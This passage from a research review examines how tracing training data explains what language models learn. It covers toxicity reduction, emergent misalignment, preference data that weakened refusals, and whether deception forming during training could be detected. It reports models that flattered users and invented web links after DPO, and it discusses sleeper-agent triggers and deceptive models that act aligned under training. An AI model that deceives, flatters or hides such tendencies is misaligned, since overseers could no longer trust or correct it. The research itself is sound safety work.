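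When Chen, Luo and Pan deleted the most influential training examples, induction heads still reached similar final scores. The model may have been able to learn the same mechanism from the remaining text, or the transformer's design may make the mechanism easy to learn from almost any text. Both may be true, and deleting more of the same transformer's training data would not show how much the design contributed.

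### Comparing the data that two learners rely on

ModelDiff, a method by Shah and colleagues, offers a partial solution. It compares two learning algorithms by the training examples their predictions depend on. The weights of a transformer do not correspond to those of a recurrent network, but both networks can learn from the same sentences, so researchers can compare how each sentence affects their predictions.

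The method starts by fitting a datamodel to each algorithm. For one test example, this gives two lists of numbers, $\tau^A$ and $\tau^B$, with an entry for every training example. ModelDiff then removes the part of one list that the other can account for:

$$r=\tau^A-\frac{\tau^A\cdot\tau^B}{\lVert\tau^B\rVert^2}\,\tau^B$$

Suppose the test object is a blue triangle and there are only two training examples, a red triangle and a blue square. If the datamodel for A gives them weights of 9 and 1, and the datamodel for B gives them 1 and 9, then $r$ is about (8.8, −1.0). The first number is large because A depends on the red triangle in a way that B doesn't.

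With real data, the researchers repeat this for many test examples and look for recurring patterns. A pattern might consist of hundreds of training images that matter to only one of the algorithms. Someone has to look at these images and guess what feature they share. The researchers test the guess by adding the suspected feature to new images and checking whether it changes the two algorithms' predictions by different amounts.

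ModelDiff can compare learned biases as well as architectures, because the "algorithms" it compares include the whole training procedure. Shah and colleagues used it, for example, to compare image classifiers with and without pretraining. For the question exercise, one could train a pretrained transformer and an untrained one on the same examples and compare which examples each relies on.

The result describes a difference between two learners on one dataset. It doesn't separate either learner's bias into architectural and learned parts, and the difference could change with the data, as in the case of bursty data. Datamodels also take too much compute for the method to be used on the pretraining of large models. People have to interpret the patterns, so the method may miss a difference that nobody thinks of an explanation for.

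### The optimiser, the tokeniser and the seed

A comparison between two architectures often changes other things too. Different architectures work best with different learning rates, so using one rate for both may favour one of them, while tuning each separately means that the optimiser settings differ. McCoy and colleagues found signs that the learning rate and the size of the internal state could also change which rule a network learned, but they left a systematic study to others.

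The tokeniser is hard to classify as either architectural or learned. Developers fix it before training as part of the model's design, but they usually build it from a sample of text. Mueller and Linzen built theirs from the pretraining text, so their comparison of texts also involves different tokenisers. They tried vocabularies of about 8,000 and 33,000 tokens. The smaller one tended to work better for small models and small amounts of text, and the larger one for large models and large amounts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the tokeniser has little effect on the relationship between losses, which is reassuring but does not rule out an effect on which of two rules a model learns.

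Chance can also look like an effect of architecture or data. For one of McCoy and colleagues' designs, changing only the random seed moved the score from 0.17 to 0.90. When the seed matters this much, comparing one run of each design cannot establish that the designs differ. Researchers often have only one run of each large model.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Together with the original models, there are 50 runs and thousands of checkpoints. Training followed a similar course in most runs, but a few were clear outliers.

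These models can be used to measure how much a learned bias varies when the architecture and data stay the same. One could fine-tune all ten models of a given size on the ambiguous questions and compare how often each one chooses the main auxiliary. Any effect of a different architecture or dataset would have to be distinguishable from that variation. Ten seeds are few for finding rare outcomes. If each run had a 10% chance of learning a different rule, there would be about a 35% chance that none of the ten did.

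## Has tracing training data helped make models safer?

Researchers have used training data to predict or reduce toxic language, malicious answers and compliance with harmful requests, in models with up to 70 billion weights. Nearly all of this work started from a behaviour they could already measure. Filters that take little compute sometimes did as well as attribution. None of the work has come close to Evan Hubinger's original hope of watching deception form during training.

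### Toxic documents and toxic tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried removing the training documents that contributed most to toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions with EK-FAC to score each document's contribution. No single sentence represents toxicity in general, so they averaged the gradients of many toxic completions. They then retrained the model from scratch without the highest-scoring documents.

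Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues noticed that documents with high scores often contained many common words and punctuation marks that had nothing to do with toxicity. A long document might also have only one toxic passage. They therefore scored each token separately and compared toxic completions with harmless ones. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

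$$S_{ij}=-(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij})$$

where $\bar g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of each kind of completion. The subtraction removes whatever helps the model produce both kinds.

They selected up to 2% of all tokens, starting with the documents that had the most high-scoring ones, and included the tokens next to them. They kept these tokens in the training data but changed the loss:

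$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $\lambda$ is 1. The first sum is the ordinary training objective, and the second penalises the model for giving a selected token a high probability.

The table shows the results for Pythia-160M. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and used a classifier to score their toxicity from 0 to 1.

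| Treatment | Average score of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Remove documents that a classifier rates as toxic | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| Fine-tune on human preferences | 0.348 | 33.0% | 26.47 |
| Steer each output with a reward model | 0.118 | 9.4% | Not reported |
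| Penalise the selected tokens | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |

Across four models with 160 million to about 1 billion weights, the penalty cut the average score by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the share of prompts by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. It worked less well on implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping. For Pythia-1B, both measures of implicit toxicity fell by a factor of just over two.

Penalising tokens worked much better than deleting documents, which suggests that a score for a whole document hides the few words that matter. But the token method also subtracted the harmless gradients and pushed the model away from the selected tokens, which deletion cannot do, and these differences may explain part of the gap. Comparing $\lambda=1$ with $\lambda=0$, which drops the selected tokens from the loss without penalising them, would isolate the effect of the penalty.

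The classifier filter also removed whole documents, yet it reduced the average score by 39%. It had some advantages, since the same classifier graded the outputs and the researchers replaced the removed documents with clean text. Still, the result suggests that influence scores had picked the wrong documents, not just that documents were too large a unit.

The penalty's success is also weak evidence about where the toxicity came from, because penalising toxic words should discourage toxic output whether or not those words caused it. Coalson and colleagues found that toxic words stayed improbable in every layer of the penalised Pythia-1B, and they argue that the model never learned toxic concepts. However, when they subtracted a "toxicity direction" from its activations, toxicity rose to the maximum. The model seems to have learned toxic concepts but also learned to suppress toxic text.

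### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Inductive bias matters directly for safety in emergent misalignment, where models fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning data is ambiguous because both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit it.

Influence functions estimate how each training example affects a test output, but a malicious answer contains many words unrelated to malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It measures how strongly the activations $a(x)$ on a test prompt point in that direction, and estimates how each training example affects this quantity.

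They also derive two methods that need less compute. Treating the Hessian as the identity matrix and ignoring how the weights connect the test prompt to the training example reduces the score to the product of $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection Difference, a method from Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, replaces that gradient with the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the model's own response $y'$. Vector Filter uses only the activations on $y$. The table omits signs and constants.

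| Method | Score of a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L$ | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | $\nabla\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L$ | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | $v^\top\big(a(y)-a(y')\big)$ | 142 |
| Vector Filter | $v^\top a(y)$ | 57 |

The often-quoted twentyfold speed-up comes from Vector Filter, while Concept Influence itself takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function. But Vector Filter can give a high score to a response that the model would have written anyway, even though training on that response would change the model little.

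Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half normal and half misaligned. They ranked the examples, removed some, retrained the models and had a language model grade the answers. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models less "evil", and ranking by Concept Influence worked best. On the insecure-code dataset, the "evil" score was about 1% after training on all the examples and about 10% after training on only the most influential ones.

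They also tested OASST1, a real dataset of conversations with assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38% to 67% and its rate of harmful output by about two percentage points. According to the summary by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers work, training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with less harmful output. The low-compute methods did worse when the fine-tuning data and the test prompts covered very different subjects.

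The retraining tests are good evidence that the method can find harmful fine-tuning examples. But the scores don't explain why a model would generalise from insecure code to malice. That tendency was already present when fine-tuning began, so it more likely comes from the pretraining data, which these experiments did not score.

### Preference data that weakened refusals

Developers often finish training a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better response more likely relative to the other. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from such pairs before training on them.

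Researchers ran the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset through a model, extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, and looked for groups of features that were more active in the chosen responses. They used these groups to predict how training would change the model's own responses, then trained it and measured the changes. Predictions about features across the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation ($R^2=0.9$), while predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

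Goodfire's main dataset was Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on this data, models complied with harmful requests more often. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the research, traces part of this increase to prompts that present a harmful request as fiction, where the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. The data had made the models more compliant in general, which was partly an improvement because they also refused fewer harmless requests.

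To correct this, the researchers changed the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted property. If chosen responses tend to have that property, the correction removes the model's incentive to copy it. A negative $\lambda$ encourages a property instead. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this restored refusals of harmful requests more consistently than filtering the data did, and kept much of the gain in general ability.

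Narrower problems were harder to fix. After DPO, the model flattered people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics and invented web links when asked about sensitive topics. The researchers tried to correct four such behaviours, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. When they removed examples of an odd genre of fan fiction, the model still became somewhat more willing to write it. They suspect that related examples taught the same behaviour, much as language models can learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related phrases.

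Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, its platform for designing models, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be valuable. This is feasible because Dolci is public. In Goodfire's best check so far, its researchers deliberately altered 5% of the data to make the model mention goblins in about half of its responses. Their corrections greatly reduced these mentions.

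Goodfire's longer-term aim, described in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, is training in which developers choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model could learn the arithmetic from a sum explained by a pirate without picking up the accent. According to the essay, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to represent the accent another way. The essay says other algorithms work for simple behaviours, but that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so the tools for reading them may go out of date.

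### When the model writes its own training data

The effects of training data are harder to trace in reinforcement learning because the model generates much of the data. Developers reward its responses, known as rollouts, and update it to make the rewarded ones more likely. Removing one rollout changes the model, which changes the rollouts it generates later.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. He trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He began with brief ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples, then gave a bonus to some rollouts containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had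 no effect.

Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to "QZXBT", identified the responsible rollouts as well as attribution methods did. The attribution methods had at first seemed to work because about 40% of their top-ranked rollouts were correct, compared with 9% by chance.

The training algorithm explains this result. It compares each rollout with others for the same prompt, using

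$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and $A_i$ determines how strongly the update favours that rollout. If every rollout earns the same reward, the group contributes nothing. A bonus for one of them creates a difference and therefore a gradient. The methods had found the steps at which the model learned something, without showing what it learned.

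Scoring each rollout separately gave results that changed with the random seed, and even with a new sample of responses from the same checkpoint. Only the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in the expected direction for all three seeds. This agrees with Coalson and colleagues' finding that scores for individual tokens are more useful, although this experiment was small and had a single author.

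Some researchers already use attribution to choose data for reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, uses approximate attribution scores to filter rollouts before each update. Given Nautiyal's results, it seems worth comparing any such filter with one that uses only gradient size.

### What should count as success?

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper with no new experiments, Matlin and colleagues separate five claims that people often run together:

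| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This data contributed to the behaviour | An attribution estimate for a stated change in the data | Whether similar data will be useful later |
| This property of the data explains why | Comparison with rival explanations, such as shared words | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The relationship predicts new cases | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
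| Changing the data helps | A controlled comparison that also checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, or the change works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's computation in this way | A tested account that links data, internal structure and behaviour | Which data to use next |

Past contribution doesn't guarantee future value, because data that built an ability may have nothing left to teach.

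Matlin and colleagues also want to compare attribution with methods that need less computing, while keeping the total computing equal. Researchers would use attribution on one body of text to find a useful property, turn that property into a simple filter, and apply the filter to new text. Competing filters would get the same total amount of computing, including the amount used to find the property through attribution, and could use any left over for more training. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if attribution doesn't outperform the other methods.

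*IF-GUIDE* has not passed this test. Its researchers used the selected tokens to train other models, but always on the same text. Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion weights took 145 hours on one high-end processor, which they cut to 7.5 hours by using a smaller model and faster arithmetic. The sample protocol in the position paper allows perplexity to rise by at most 1%. The token penalty exceeded that limit when applied from the start of training, raising perplexity by 4% for Pythia-160M and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, but raised it by at most 0.5% when applied in later fine-tuning.

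The size of the models in retraining tests depends heavily on which stage of training the researchers repeated:

| Study | Largest model (weights) | Stage repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Data Attribution | 160 million | Pretraining |
| IF-Guide | About 1 billion | Pretraining |
| IF-Guide | 2.8 billion | Further training on web text |
| Concept Influence | 8 billion | Fine-tuning |
| Anatomy of Post-Training | 70 billion | Preference training |

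The last study compared features of the responses and did not estimate the influence of individual examples. All of these models have publicly available weights, so the results give little evidence about whether frontier developers trace the data behind their own models.

### How far is this from seeing deception form?

Each method above needs something to measure, such as a toxicity score, an activation direction for "evil" or a refusal rate. A deceptive model would answer like an aligned one during training, so attribution could not use those answers to trace the deception to training data. Researchers could instead measure an activation direction for deception, but they would first have to show that it responds to a model's own deception and not merely to text about lying.

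The closest result comes from work on sleeper agents by Kowal and colleagues, who report that crosscoder features can identify the fine-tuning data that plants a hidden trigger, even when the investigator doesn't know the trigger. This would help against deliberate tampering. But planted data is concentrated and unusual, and the data behind a tendency that develops in ordinary training may not be. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues that found sycophancy so widespread in a preference dataset that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data.

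These safety studies also don't follow a behaviour as it develops. Coalson and colleagues scored the data with a trained model, and Bhalla and colleagues compared models before and after DPO. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* studied induction heads as they formed, but its researchers already knew what an induction head does and how to recognise one. Nobody has a comparable description of the components that would make a model deceptive.
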